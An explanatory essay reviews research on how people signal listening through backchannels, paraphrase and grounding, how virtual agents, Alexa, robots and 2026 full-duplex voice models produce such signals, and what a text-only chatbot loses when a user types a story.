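# How text-only chatbots show that they are listening, and where the text channel runs out

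## How do people show each other that they are listening?

Conversational listening means following what a speaker says, making sense of it, and letting the speaker know that this is happening. People mostly let the speaker know while the speaker is still talking, by looking at them, nodding, murmuring "mm-hm", or wincing at the bad part. A text-only agent, a conversational program that reads and writes typed messages and has no voice, face or body, can do none of this. It can show attention only in words, and only after the user presses send. How much it loses depends on what these signals do in conversations between people, which psychologists and linguists have studied since the 1950s.

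### Listening, its signs, and feeling heard

In *The Power of Listening at Work*, a review of research on listening in organisations, Kluger and Itzchakov (2021) distinguish three parts of listening: what goes on in the listener's head, which nobody else can observe; the behaviour that the speaker can see or hear; and the judgement that the speaker then forms. A person who is following closely tends to look and sound like it, and the speaker draws conclusions from that. But no single behaviour is necessary for good listening, or enough to prove it. People listen well over the telephone without eye contact, and well-timed advice can come across as good listening, although advice usually counts as a sign of poor listening.

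In Kluger and Itzchakov's account, the mental part of listening includes attention (how far the listener focuses on the message), comprehension (how far the listener takes up the speaker's own frame of reference, emotional as well as factual) and benevolent intention (wanting to help the speaker reach their own insights, without judging them). The speaker has to infer all of this from what the listener says and does. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* (Moin, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual cues. Listeners convey attention mostly through eye contact, posture, an open facial expression and nods, and comprehension mostly through words, by asking open questions and paraphrasing (restating the speaker's content in other words). They show good intention through tone of voice, soft hedges like "perhaps" or "might", and validating remarks, such as thanking the speaker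 for sharing something.

Moin and colleagues also tested training in high-quality listening as a whole. They paired participants to talk about one partner's character strengths, after showing some of the listeners a training video. In those pairs, both people reported more positivity resonance, a brief shared state of warmth and mutual concern. Their sense of being authentic and their anxiety did not change. Kluger and Itzchakov had found that workplace listening courses change what trainees do, but nobody had shown that the trainees' customers, patients or subordinates notice a difference. Better listening behaviour does not necessarily make people feel more listened to.

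Feeling heard is the speaker's sense that the other person paid attention, understood and showed respect. In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) reviewed research on couples, health care, organisations and communication. They found many related concepts but no agreed definition, and proposed one with five components. People feel heard when they have voice (they could say what they wanted), when they receive attention, empathy and respect, and when they sense common ground, the feeling that "we understand each other". The researchers tried out 16 questions on 194 Dutch adults, who recalled online conversations, and then tested the resulting eight-question scale on 1,000 people in the United States. The components were so closely correlated that the researchers treat feeling heard as a single thing. Among 15 related variables, including how intimate the two people were and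 how well they knew each other, it was the best predictor of how people intended to behave in a conflict.

The scale records an impression and doesn't measure whether the other person was listening. That is appropriate for a study of feelings, but a listener could in principle score well just by appearing to listen.

### Active listening

The advice to let a speaker hear that you are listening comes from *Active Listening* (1957), an essay the psychologists Carl Rogers and Richard Farson wrote for the University of Chicago's Industrial Relations Center. (Some reference works date it to 1987, when it was reprinted in an anthology on business communication.) Rogers was a founder of humanistic psychotherapy, in which the therapist tries to understand clients from their own point of view and leaves the solutions to them. The essay applied that approach to the ordinary problems of any job.

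Rogers and Farson claimed that people who receive active listening become more emotionally mature, less defensive and more democratic. They said the listener has to hold the attitudes behind the method for this to happen. They warned that anyone who uses it only as a technique will come across as "empty and sterile", and that colleagues will quickly notice.

The technique spread further than the condition Rogers and Farson attached to it. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* recounts how Tom Gordon, a student of Rogers, taught active listening to parents, teachers and business leaders in a series of bestsellers from the 1970s on. The term now usually means showing that one is listening, for example by paraphrasing, naming the speaker's feelings and asking open questions. Kluger and Itzchakov dislike this change in meaning so much that they avoid the term. For machines, though, the later,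 narrower sense is the usable one, because a program can produce a paraphrase regardless of what one believes about its attitudes. Rogers and Farson's warning then becomes a testable prediction that people will notice when a listener uses the technique without the attitudes.

### Backchannels

Listeners usually paraphrase after the speaker has stopped, but they give many of their signals during the speaker's turn, the stretch of talk that one person has before the other takes over. The linguist Victor Yngve named these signals in 1970, when he described a second line, the back channel, on which a listener can send a quick "yes" or "uh-huh" while the speaker keeps the turn. The term "backchannel" now covers any such signal, including nods and murmurs.

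Theories of communication had mostly ignored listeners. Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, blame this partly on the habit of treating written text as the model for all language. They also partly blame the classic engineering picture of communication, in which information flows one way at a time and the receiver cannot respond until it becomes the sender. That picture is a fairly exact description of a chat window, but a poor one of two people talking.

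Goodwin (1986), in *Between and Within*, used recordings of natural conversation to distinguish two kinds of backchannel, continuers and assessments. With a continuer, typically "uh huh", the listener shows that they know the speaker is in the middle of something longer, and passes up the chance to take a fuller turn or ask for clarification. With an assessment, the listener reacts to the content. In one recording, a woman answers a piece of news with a drawn-out "oh wow". She is treating the news as remarkable, so she must have worked out what was remarkable about it.

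### Grounding: acknowledging and demonstrating

Backchannels are part of what Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding, the work two people do together to establish that the listener has understood the speaker. In one of their examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She asks "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he uttered the question at the start but did not succeed in asking it until she understood it. Every contribution to a conversation therefore has a presentation phase, in which one person puts something forward, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it.

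Two people in conversation aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, so the evidence they need depends on what they are doing. Gossip requires less than dictating a telephone number. Clark and Brennan insist that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't just assume it until something goes wrong. The most basic evidence is continued attention, which speakers monitor moment by moment. If the listener turns away or looks puzzled, the speaker usually does something about it. A relevant next turn is also evidence, because a sensible answer shows that the question got through. Acknowledgements, such as nods and "uh huhs", show that the listener has received a message but not what they made of it. The medium affects which kinds of evidence people can use and how much effort each takes.

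Clark and Brennan built on *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which drew the distinction that matters most for a text-only agent, between saying that you understand and demonstrating it. A listener can say they understand with "I see" or "uh huh", which takes almost no effort and commits them to very little. They can demonstrate it by, for instance, paraphrasing what they took the speaker to mean. A paraphrase is useful evidence of understanding because it can be wrong, and if it is, the speaker can catch the mistake.

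Clark and Schaefer rank the kinds of evidence roughly from weak to strong: continued attention, starting the relevant next contribution, acknowledgement, demonstration, and display, which means repeating the other person's words exactly. Display's top place looks odd, because Clark and Schaefer describe it as showing what the listener heard, and exact repetition proves no more than that. The ranking makes sense for names and numbers, where the exact words matter. But display seems to me to rank much lower as proof that someone has understood an account of a bad week at work.

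People also don't want the strongest evidence all the time. Clark and Schaefer observe that each round of acceptance calls for weaker evidence than the one before, since otherwise no exchange would ever end. For example, one person reads out a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other ends the exchange with thanks. In the same recordings of British conversation, people who got an answer to a question added a spoken follow-up such as "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone. This fits the idea that people respond aloud when the other person can't see them nod, although telephone calls may also differ in purpose from face-to-face conversations.

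### What happens to a story when the listener is not following

Bavelas and colleagues asked whether listeners' signals affect the speaker. They distinguished generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", which would suit almost any story at almost any point, from specific responses, which suit only that moment in the story. One listener looked frightened just as the narrator described being ordered into a car by a stranger. Another finished the narrator's sentence, and the narrator adopted the words. The distinction is close to Goodwin's. Either kind of response can be spoken or gestured, though "yeah" is usually generic and a wince is specific.

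In their first experiment, they analysed 39 pairs of students who were strangers to each other. In each pair, one student told the other, face to face, about a close call, a time when something bad almost happened. Some listeners only had to listen, some had to be ready to summarise the story in a sentence, and some had to be ready to retell it in detail. A fourth group had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the narrator was talking.

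In the first minute of the story, listeners who were free to pay attention made about 13 generic and 4 specific responses, or one response every three and a half seconds. The counters made 6 generic responses and hardly any specific ones (0.3 on average). Having to memorise the story for retelling did not reduce responses, so mental effort in itself was not the obstacle. Narrators also told their stories less well to counters. Raters who watched with the listener's half of the screen covered scored the telling of these stories 2.15 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the rest, although different raters had judged the plots equally promising.

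This design had an obvious weakness, because the narrators had heard the instructions, knew that their listener was busy counting, and may have stopped trying. So in the second experiment, with 24 pairs, the experimenter briefed the listener alone, and the narrator knew only that the listener would be listening for something. Half of the listeners had to follow the gist, and the rest had to press a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with *t*. Those pressing the button looked at the narrator constantly and listened hard, but they were attending to letters rather than the story.

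The *t*-counters' generic responses fell only to about 80% of the normal rate, but their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08. The narrators also told the endings badly, though these should have been the dramatic part. Bavelas and colleagues counted four faults: stopping abruptly, talking on and on, choppy delivery, and arguing that the close call really had been close. Stories told to the *t*-counters averaged 2.25 of these faults, compared with 0.40 for the others. One of the better storytellers, who had worked as a logger, built up smoothly to the moment when a falling tree clipped his foot. His listener nodded slightly and smiled. The narrator then left sentences unfinished, explained again that there had been no escape route, and remarked that he did not know how exciting it was.

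Because Bavelas and colleagues assigned listeners at random, they can conclude that a listener who is not following the meaning makes the telling worse. They think the missing winces and gasps spoiled the stories, but they concede that they cannot confirm this from their data. A flat story also gives a listener less to react to, and this circularity rules out the usual statistical test for an intermediate cause. The researchers also caution against treating generic responses as an inferior kind of listening, since these were the most common responses among people who were listening normally.

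Tolins and Fox Tree (2014), in *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development*, found that after a generic response such as "uh huh", storytellers tend to go on to a new event, while after a specific one such as a gasp, they say more about the event they have just told. *The Distracted Ear* (2024), an analysis of 30 pairs in which the listener was either attending normally or distracted, found that when listeners attended normally, specific feedback was more frequent where the narration was better. This is a correlation, and here too good narration may prompt specific feedback as well as result from it.

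Bavelas and colleagues review older experiments that found similar effects in simpler tasks. Speakers who gave instructions over an intercom used more words when they got less feedback from the listener. In a similar task, speakers also used more words when the feedback came late, as it always does from a text-only agent.

### How well speakers can tell

If speakers lean on these signals so heavily, one might expect them to be good at reading them. Collins, Minson and colleagues (2023), in *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation*, tested this in five studies with 1,225 people in all, and found that they are not. People's minds wandered from the conversation 24% of the time, and their partners mostly missed it. (The figure is not a freak. Faber, Rees and D'Mello, in *Mind wandering during conversations affects subjective but not objective outcomes*, got about 19% from 144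 people negotiating by computer.)

In one of the studies, 200 people talked in pairs over Zoom for 25 minutes. Every five minutes, each person privately reported whether they were listening and whether they thought their partner was. According to UCLA Anderson Review, participants judged their partner correctly 70% of the time. If partners were attentive about 76% of the time, someone who always answered "yes, listening" would have done at least as well. When listeners reported that their minds had wandered, nearly 80% of their partners reported at the same moment that they felt heard.

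Collins and colleagues then manipulated attention. They had 302 people talk in pairs, in person, for five minutes while a screen in the room played commercials. One partner sat with their back to the screen. The other was told to listen, to watch the commercials, or to watch the commercials while pretending to listen. Those told only to watch expected their partners to notice their inattention, and predicted a rating of 4.78 out of 6, compared with 5.32 and 5.25 in the other groups. Their partners actually gave them 5.18, close to the other groups' 5.36 and 5.42.

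Outside observers did no better. About 300 online participants watched one-minute clips, with tips on cues such as nodding and smiling, and correctly identified which of three instructions the listener had been given 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They judged 75% of the people who were concentrating on the commercials to be attentive listeners. Even when 90 participants watched muted ten-second clips of their own faces, recorded a few minutes earlier, they were wrong 36% of the time about whether they had been listening or attending to song lyrics.

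In one study, more than 300 people held ten-minute Zoom conversations, and the researchers told all the listeners to come across as excellent ones. For some of the listeners, software garbled a quarter, half or three quarters of what their partner said. Speakers rated the engagement of listeners who heard everything at 6.22 out of 7, and of those who could make out only a quarter of the words at 6.00. The garbling had slightly more effect on answers to questions about warmth. Speakers felt less validated and less cared for when three quarters of their words were garbled, but not at the milder levels.

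These findings seem to conflict with those of Bavelas and colleagues, whose distracted listeners made narrators tell their stories less well. The difference is partly due to the task. People listening for every *t* can't also follow the meaning, whereas someone half-watching commercials can still catch enough to react in the right places, and some of Collins's listeners were actively trying to look attentive. The two teams also measured different things. Bavelas and colleagues looked at how well people told their stories and never asked the narrators to judge the listener, and a speaker may well falter without working out why. The results do agree that listeners can easily produce generic signals, the kind speakers see most, without comprehension. The *t*-counters kept up most of their nodding and murmuring, with good timing, while following none of the story.

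Rogers and Farson expected people to notice quickly when the technique was insincere. This seems too optimistic, at least for nods, eye contact and "mm-hm" in a short conversation.

Speakers also make the opposite mistake, taking disagreement for poor listening. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults that varied whether the listener turned out afterwards to agree, while keeping the listening the same or varying it separately. Speakers consistently rated listeners who disagreed as worse listeners. This happened in chat as well as on video, so a reply may seem more attentive just because it agrees.

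In her doctoral dissertation, *From Conversation to Connection* (2024), Collins describes listening as attention, then processing, then expression. Only the expression reaches the other person, so listeners can fake attention, as she had pointed out in *When listening is spoken* (2022). She therefore wants listeners to respond more often in words that draw on what the speaker said, by paraphrasing, referring back to something said earlier or asking a follow-up question. Such replies are harder to produce without having taken anything in, which is also Clark and Schaefer's point about demonstration, but it is less clear how much harder. The people with garbled audio were holding a conversation, so presumably they had to say something too, and their partners still felt heard even though half of the words were missing.

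## Do machines with a voice or a body gain from nods and murmurs?

A machine can nod and murmur at suitable moments without understanding the story, as the *t*-counters did in the experiment by Bavelas and colleagues. It tracks the speaker's voice, and sometimes their head and gaze, to find points where a human listener would probably respond. It then nods or says "mm-hm" without taking the turn. Such machines are useful for research because an experimenter can change the nods while keeping the rest of the listener the same, which is hard to do with people.

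### How a machine picks its moment

The classic example is the Rapport Agent, an animated character that a team at the University of Southern California built to listen to stories. *Virtual Rapport* (Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, 2006) describes how it works. The speaker sits in front of a monitor that shows the character's head at life size. A stereo camera tracks the position and angle of the speaker's head, and software picks out nods, head shakes and changes of gaze. Because the chair is fixed, the head's position also shows whether the speaker is leaning. A second program ignores the words but measures the loudness of the speaker's voice through a microphone and estimates its pitch every 20 milliseconds.

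A set of rules then determines how the character responds to the speaker. If the speaker's pitch drops or their voice gets louder, the character nods. If the speaker stumbles over a word, the character shifts its posture or gaze. If the speaker leans, looks away, nods or shakes their head, the character copies the movement. The pitch rule comes from research on English and Japanese conversation, in which listeners tend to respond just after the speaker's pitch has been low for a moment.

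The rules also involve chance. For example, at a suitable moment the character nods with a probability of 0.6 or glances up with a probability of 0.2, provided it is looking straight ahead. An earlier version always answered the same cue with the same movement, and the repetition made people feel they were talking to a robot.

Newer systems mostly replace such hand-written rules with models trained on recorded conversations, and some of these models use the speaker's words. In *RESPOND* (Lee, Andrist and colleagues, 2026), a speech recogniser transcribes the speaker. As each word arrives, a small language model reads the last five seconds of the transcript and predicts whether a listener would stay silent, give a backchannel or take the turn. On a set of face-to-face conversations, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 82% for a system that also used sound and video. The gap was wider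 for backchannels alone, where the text-only model got 0.70 and the other system 0.91 on a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Transcription also takes between a quarter and half a second, so a murmur based on it can come late.

On a second set of recordings, the model mostly confused backchannels with silence. Lee and colleagues point out that either is often acceptable, so some of these errors may not matter to a speaker.

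Choosing what to say is harder than choosing when to say it. "Yeah!" and "yeah?" mean different things, and "wow" suits only some news. In *Aligning Backchannel and Dialogue Context Representations via Contrastive LLM Fine-Tuning*, Qian and Skantze (2026) trained models on about 105,000 backchannels from American telephone calls to match each one to the conversation before it. Given the words of the previous five turns and the last second of audio, their best model ranked the real backchannel in the top tenth of the candidates 50% of the time. This fell to 40% with only one previous turn and 29% with the audio alone, compared with 10% for guessing. A machine can time a generic "mm-hm" from the speaker's intonation, but it needs some grasp of the conversation to choose a fitting response.

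### What the Rapport Agent did for speakers

In the first test, Gratch and colleagues had 28 employees of their institute describe a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon. They told the speakers that the character on the screen reproduced the movements of a real listener behind a partition. The Rapport Agent controlled the character for 16 speakers. For the other 12, the character followed a random script of head turns and posture shifts, without nods.

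People talked to the responsive character for a median of about three minutes, compared with just over a minute and a half for the random one. They also spoke more fluently to the responsive character, with about 8 "ums", stutters and similar disfluencies a minute instead of 13. Some waited for a nod after asking whether the listener had understood so far. Two people who had the random character said afterwards that they had kept their stories short because the listener seemed uninterested, although it had done nothing to express boredom. But the groups did not differ significantly in how connected they felt to the listener, and only about 30% of those with the responsive character felt any connection.

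The random character had neither nods nor responsive timing, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) tried to separate them in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, a study of 131 people from the Los Angeles area. The speakers retold two clips from a training video about sexual harassment. Twenty-four talked to the responsive character, and another 24 talked to a character that replayed the movements from an earlier speaker's session. The second group saw about as much nodding as the first, but the nods were unrelated to what they were saying or doing.

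On a scale from 0 to 8, speakers rated their rapport with the responsive character at 5.04 and with the replayed one at 4.79. Those who talked to a human listener face to face rated it at 5.53. The responsive character's score did not differ significantly from either of the others, though speakers found the human more trustworthy.

Gratch and colleagues did find an effect on speech. They compared 12 pairs of speakers in which one person had seen a replay of the other's session. Those who saw the replay used 6.1 fillers such as "um" a minute, compared with 3.8 for the others. They also used more words (459 compared with 299) and produced more disfluencies in total. The researchers concluded that it matters whether the nods respond to the speaker.

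This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the full groups of 24, the rates were 6.1 and 5.7 fillers a minute, which is hardly a difference, so the result depends a lot on which 12 pairs the researchers drew. They drew a subsample because they had played some of the recordings to more than one person. The word counts are also hard to interpret, because longer stories counted as a sign of engagement in 2006 but went with the badly timed nods in 2007. The task was different, and people may ramble about harassment for different reasons than about a cartoon, but if so, the length of a story is not much use as a measure of rapport.

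In a later study, *Don’t Just Stare at Me!*, Wang and Gratch (2010) tested whether simply looking attentive would be enough. They analysed 133 people who each told stories to one of three characters. One looked at the speaker, nodded and copied their posture. Another looked at the speaker the whole time but never nodded, and the third mostly gazed around the room. On an eight-point scale, speakers rated their rapport with the nodding character at 4.61. The staring character scored 3.49, only slightly above the inattentive one at 3.34. Speakers were also least fluent with the staring character, at 37 disfluencies a minute compared with 22 for the nodding one, and described it as the tensest.

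### A smart speaker that murmured at random

The institute behind the Rapport Agent also built SimSensei Kiosk, a virtual interviewer that gives spoken continuers during small talk with people who have depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a precedent for its own experiment, which used a machine that had no face and could not listen.

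The researchers wanted Amazon's Alexa to respond to what people said, for example with "I am sorry to hear that" after bad news. But Alexa handles short commands, and sending longer speech to Amazon's servers took too long for Alexa to respond in time. It would also have meant uploading people's private disclosures. So the researchers wrote a program that could not hear the user and quietly said "hm", "yeah", "go on" or "I see" after preset pauses of 7 to 50 seconds.

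Forty people, mostly students, each answered four questions from Alexa about their work, goals, choices and relationships, with the researchers out of the room. Alexa murmured while some participants talked and stayed silent for the rest.

The murmurs raised the score for perceived active listening, measured with statements such as "Alexa was sensitive to what I was saying", from 2.56 to 3.91 out of 10. This is a fairly large effect, about three quarters of a standard deviation, but even the higher score is low.

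The effects on what people disclosed were much less clear. Compared with the control group, people who heard the murmurs did not talk for longer, use more words or more positive words, or feel more supported, and their moods did not change more. They did use more negative emotional words (0.70% of what they said, compared with 0.40%), perhaps because they were opening up about their troubles. But they also found the way Alexa talked to them more irritating (3.70 out of 10, compared with 2.25), and irritated people may use more negative words too.

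Cho and colleagues summarise the results more favourably, saying that backchannels lead to more emotional disclosure and more positive words. They base this on a mediation analysis, which estimates whether one thing affects another by way of a third. People who heard murmurs tended to see Alexa as a better listener, and people who saw it that way tended to feel more supported and use more positive words. But the researchers manipulated only the murmurs, so the second link is a correlation. Someone already well disposed towards Alexa might have rated it as both a better listener and more supportive.

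### A robot that murmured and then replied

In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) compared backchannels with fuller replies. They recruited 65 adults and analysed data from 60, with 20 in each of three groups. Each person talked to a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, which asked nine questions. The first was whether the person would like to be famous, and the last was whose death in their family they would find most disturbing.

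In the control group the robot only asked its questions. In the second group it also gave backchannels while the person was speaking. The system used acoustic rules to time them, waiting for a pause of at least 0.8 seconds after at least 1.5 seconds of speech and leaving at least three seconds between backchannels. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified what the person had said as positive, negative or neutral, and the robot said something like "oh wow", "oh no" or "uh-huh", with a matching expression. In the third group the robot did all this and also gave a short spoken reply once the person had finished. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to paraphrase what the person said and to reflect and validate their feelings, without asking a question.

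Participants rated how much the robot seemed to pay attention to what they said, on a four-point scale. The averages were 2.45 for the control robot, 2.60 for the one with backchannels and 3.40 for the one that also replied. The first two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.49), but the third was clearly higher than both. The robot's behaviour accounted for about 27% of the variation in these ratings.

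The backchannels made people's faces more expressive, though people did not conclude that the robot was listening. Software that scores facial expressiveness from 0 to 100 gave a median of 17 in the control group and about 43 in both of the other groups, so the reply had no further effect on expressiveness. People may have been responding to the robot's own expressions, since it smiled or looked concerned as it murmured.

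The results for self-disclosure fall in between. The median number of utterances rose from 249 in the control group to 500 with backchannels and 626 with backchannels and replies. Only the increase from 249 to 626 was statistically significant, though the increase from 249 to 500 came close (*p* = 0.06). The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how much information, thought and feeling each answer revealed, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of two people. A general comparison of the three groups found no significant differences in these ratings. A test for a steady rise across the groups just reached significance for information and feeling (*p* = 0.049 and 0.046), but not for thought. People did not see the replying robot as significantly more empathetic, and they felt no closer to it.

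Tran and colleagues don't address why Alexa's random murmurs improved perceived listening when the robot's better-informed ones did not, and they cite the Alexa study as if it had found a general increase in support and disclosure. Perhaps any sound helps a speaker on a table, which otherwise shows no sign of activity, whereas a robot with a face already seems present. The questions also differed between the studies, and with 20 people per group, either study could have missed or exaggerated a moderate effect. One participant in the backchannel group called the robot's comments during their speech "awkward". Participants who also got replies were more forgiving of bad timing.

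### Voice systems in 2026

Ordinary voice assistants could not murmur at the right moment because they waited for the user to fall silent before producing anything. Silence is also a poor sign that the user has finished. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Talking Turns* that people's pauses within their own turns tend to be longer than the gaps between speakers. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it does not have to wait for silence.

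A full-duplex model will not necessarily backchannel. Arora and colleagues recorded about four hours of conversation with Moshi, an early full-duplex model, and another four with a conventional system that chained separate programs for hearing, answering and speaking. The 11 participants were mostly the researchers and their colleagues. To judge the timing, the team trained a separate model on human telephone calls to predict, every 40 milliseconds, what the speakers would do next. Both systems rarely backchanneled. Moshi did talk over people, but often at moments when a human listener would have been unlikely to.

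Two releases in 2026 brought full-duplex conversation to larger models. On 11 May, the AI company Thinking Machines announced a research preview of what it calls interaction models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. According to the company's page, *Interaction Models*, the system alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text input and generating 200 milliseconds of output. There are no fixed turns, so the model also takes in silence and overlapping speech. A second model works on harder problems in the background. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* says the system can give backchannels while the user is speaking.

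The company's tests mainly measure speed, timing and accuracy. Its model took 0.40 seconds to respond after the user's turn, compared with 0.57 for the fastest rival in the comparison. It also scored 77.8 on a benchmark of conversational behaviour, where the next best system scored 54.3. That benchmark plays recorded speech to the model and includes a check of whether it copes with a user's backchannels, such as "mm-hm", but it does not test whether the model's own backchannels help the user.

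OpenAI released GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 and made it the basis of ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. The model says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user talks, and stays quiet if the user needs time to think. OpenAI opened the model to outside developers on 10 September with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

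OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with its previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, and reports that they strongly preferred the new one. The comparison covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, but not whether people felt heard. It also can't show what the murmurs contributed, because the two systems differ in many other ways, including how often they cut people off.

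Neither company has published a test of whether users feel heard. The academic studies came closer, with questions about whether the machine was attentive, sensitive or empathetic, but none used a full measure of feeling heard like the one by Roos and colleagues.

### The signal and its timing

The presence of a nod or murmur seems to matter more than its timing in making users feel listened to. Alexa's murmurs made it seem a better listener even though they had no connection to the user's speech. The Rapport Agent received almost the same rapport score with replayed nods as with responsive ones.

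Results from another group in the 2007 experiment support the same conclusion. Twenty speakers talked to a character that copied, in real time, the head movements of a person listening to them. Despite the human timing, their average rapport score was 4.46, the lowest of the four groups and significantly below the score for talking face to face. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the human listeners often reacted with facial expressions, which the equipment did not capture, while the Rapport Agent nodded reliably.

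Timing matters more for avoiding harm. Alexa's random murmurs irritated people. In a pilot study by Lee and colleagues, six people adjusted how often a voice agent gave backchannels, and found them natural at the end of a sentence but disruptive in the middle. Good timing may also help people speak fluently, although the main evidence is the 12 pairs from 2007. Timing may matter more with children. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which children preferred a robot with well-timed backchannels to one whose backchannels were unrelated to what the children said.

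A text-only agent can easily copy the words of a backchannel but normally not their timing, except in a few experimental chats where messages may overlap. A listener who says "mm-hm" during a story lets the speaker continue instead of taking a turn. But once the user has sent a message, it is already the agent's turn, and a bare "mm-hm" uses the whole turn on an acknowledgement.

To display a spoken conversation as text, ChatGPT's voice mode has to cut continuous, overlapping speech into separate messages, and a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become its own message (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*).

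The robot's spoken reply is easier to carry over to text because it consisted of words and came after the person had finished. It also produced the largest gain in perceived listening in the robot study. But Tran and colleagues never tested the reply without the murmurs and facial expressions that came before it, and a text agent would have to rely on the reply alone.

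## What is lost when the conversation is typed?

Clark and Brennan named eight features of a medium that affect how easily two people can establish that they understand each other. They compared seven media, including the telephone, letters and an early form of text chat between linked terminals. Their definitions are easy to apply to chatbots, which they did not discuss.

| Feature | Face to face | Telephone | Text chat between people | Text-only chatbot |
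|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence (sharing the same surroundings) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility (seeing each other) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility (hearing each other) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality (receiving words roughly as the other party produces them) | Yes | Yes | Roughly, one message at a time | Only for the chatbot's reply |
| Simultaneity (both parties sending and receiving at once) | Yes | Yes | Partly, since messages can cross | No |
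| Sequentiality (turns stay in order) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Reviewability (going back over what the other party said) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability (rewriting in private before sending) | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the user |

People talking on the telephone can't see each other, but they can still hear each other in real time, so a listener can murmur at the right moment. When they type, they lose the voice as well, and usually the timing.

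Clark and Brennan note that a listener on the telephone can time an "okay" so precisely that it doesn't interrupt. This is difficult in typed conversation, where an "okay" at the wrong moment may disturb the other person's typing. They also observe that people try to do more in each turn when changing speakers takes a lot of effort.

Two people texting can get round some of this. Someone with a long story can send it in several short messages, and a friend can reply "oh no" after the second and then wait for the third. This works badly with an ordinary chatbot, because every message triggers a reply that usually treats the message as complete. It is easier to send the whole story at once, so the user goes without a response for longer than they would with a friend.

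The send button causes much of this loss, but text chat can work without one. Clark and Brennan mention a program called *talk*, which split the screen in two and showed each person's typing letter by letter. A few experimental systems have tried something similar with chatbots.

### What a chatbot does while the user types

While someone types to an ordinary chatbot, the words stay in a text box on their phone or computer, and the language model receives nothing until they press send. The app then passes the model the new message, as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and usually some instructions from the company that runs the service. The model processes this text and generates a reply piece by piece, which most apps display as it arrives. The model then does nothing more in that conversation until the next message.

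This makes the exchange lopsided. The user can read the reply as it appears and can often stop it halfway, but the model can't read or interrupt the user's message while the user is typing it.

The model also never receives what the user deletes. Someone who says "I should have" aloud and then breaks off has already told the listener something. Clark and Brennan note that speakers mostly have to correct themselves in public, while writers can do it before anyone sees.

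On the other hand, the model has the whole message when it starts to reply. Its attention can't have drifted halfway through, as people's did in the experiments by Collins and colleagues, although it may still misread or overlook something.

### One story, spoken and typed

Suppose a woman is sitting at a kitchen table, telling a friend about her father's death. The friend might respond like this:

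| What she says | What the friend might do |
|---|---|
| "My dad went into hospital on Monday for a routine operation." | Nods |
| "I told him I'd come by on Tuesday evening, after work." | Murmurs "mm-hm" |
| "Then a meeting ran late, so I texted him that I'd come on Wednesday instead." | Stops nodding; her face falls |
| "He died that night." | Winces and says "oh no" |
| "The last thing he sent me was a thumbs up." | Says nothing, keeps looking at her and touches her arm |

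The nod and the "mm-hm" are generic responses, while the later ones are specific to this story. A real listener might respond even more often. The story takes about twenty seconds to tell, and at the rate of the attentive listeners in the first experiment by Bavelas and colleagues, a listener would respond about six times.

Now she types the same five sentences to a chatbot, which might take her a minute and a half. She gets no response after "routine operation", none after "Wednesday instead", and none after "He died that night". She writes the sentence about the thumbs up, reads the message through and presses send. The first sign that the story has got through is a block of text that appears after she has finished telling it.

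While she is typing, she can't see any reactions to guide how she tells the story. At the table, her friend's face fell at "Wednesday instead", so she knew her friend could see what was coming and she could go straight on to the death. A puzzled look at "that night" would have prompted her to add that she meant Tuesday. At the keyboard she has to guess how much to spell out. If she doesn't write that she feels guilty about the visit, the chatbot may offer condolences for the death without addressing the guilt.

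This loss is probably smaller than the experiments with distracted listeners suggest. The narrators in those experiments sat opposite someone who didn't react as a listener normally would, whereas people don't expect a reaction while they are typing. People write letters and diaries without anyone nodding along, and a writer who bungles the ending of a story can fix it before sending.

She also can't see whether anyone is paying attention while she writes. Even someone who needs no help telling a story may want company while telling it. If she were texting her friend, she couldn't tell whether the friend was reading each message closely or making dinner. A chatbot can't pay attention while she writes, because it hasn't received the story yet. But speakers in the studies by Collins and colleagues were poor judges of attention even face to face, so she may be losing the feeling of having someone's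 attention more than any reliable information about it.

The delay also makes the reply harder to write. Clark and Brennan point out that people time their acknowledgements to show what they are acknowledging, so a wince at "He died that night" needs no explanation. A reply that arrives after all five sentences has to make clear in words which one it is responding to, and restating part of the story is an obvious way to do that.

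### How people listen in text

These problems arose in counselling before they arose with chatbots. *When 'listeners can't talk'* (Danby, Butler and Emmison, 2009) compares the openings of telephone and web sessions at Kids Help Line, an Australian counselling service for people aged up to 25. It examines two ways counsellors show that they are listening: continuers such as "Mm hm", and formulations, in which the counsellor restates part of what the client has said.

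Counsellors use formulations both on the telephone and on the web, although each medium can complicate turn-taking. A formulation is not a simple substitute for "Mm hm", because the counsellor needs something to formulate and, in a typed chat, the formulation takes up a separate message.

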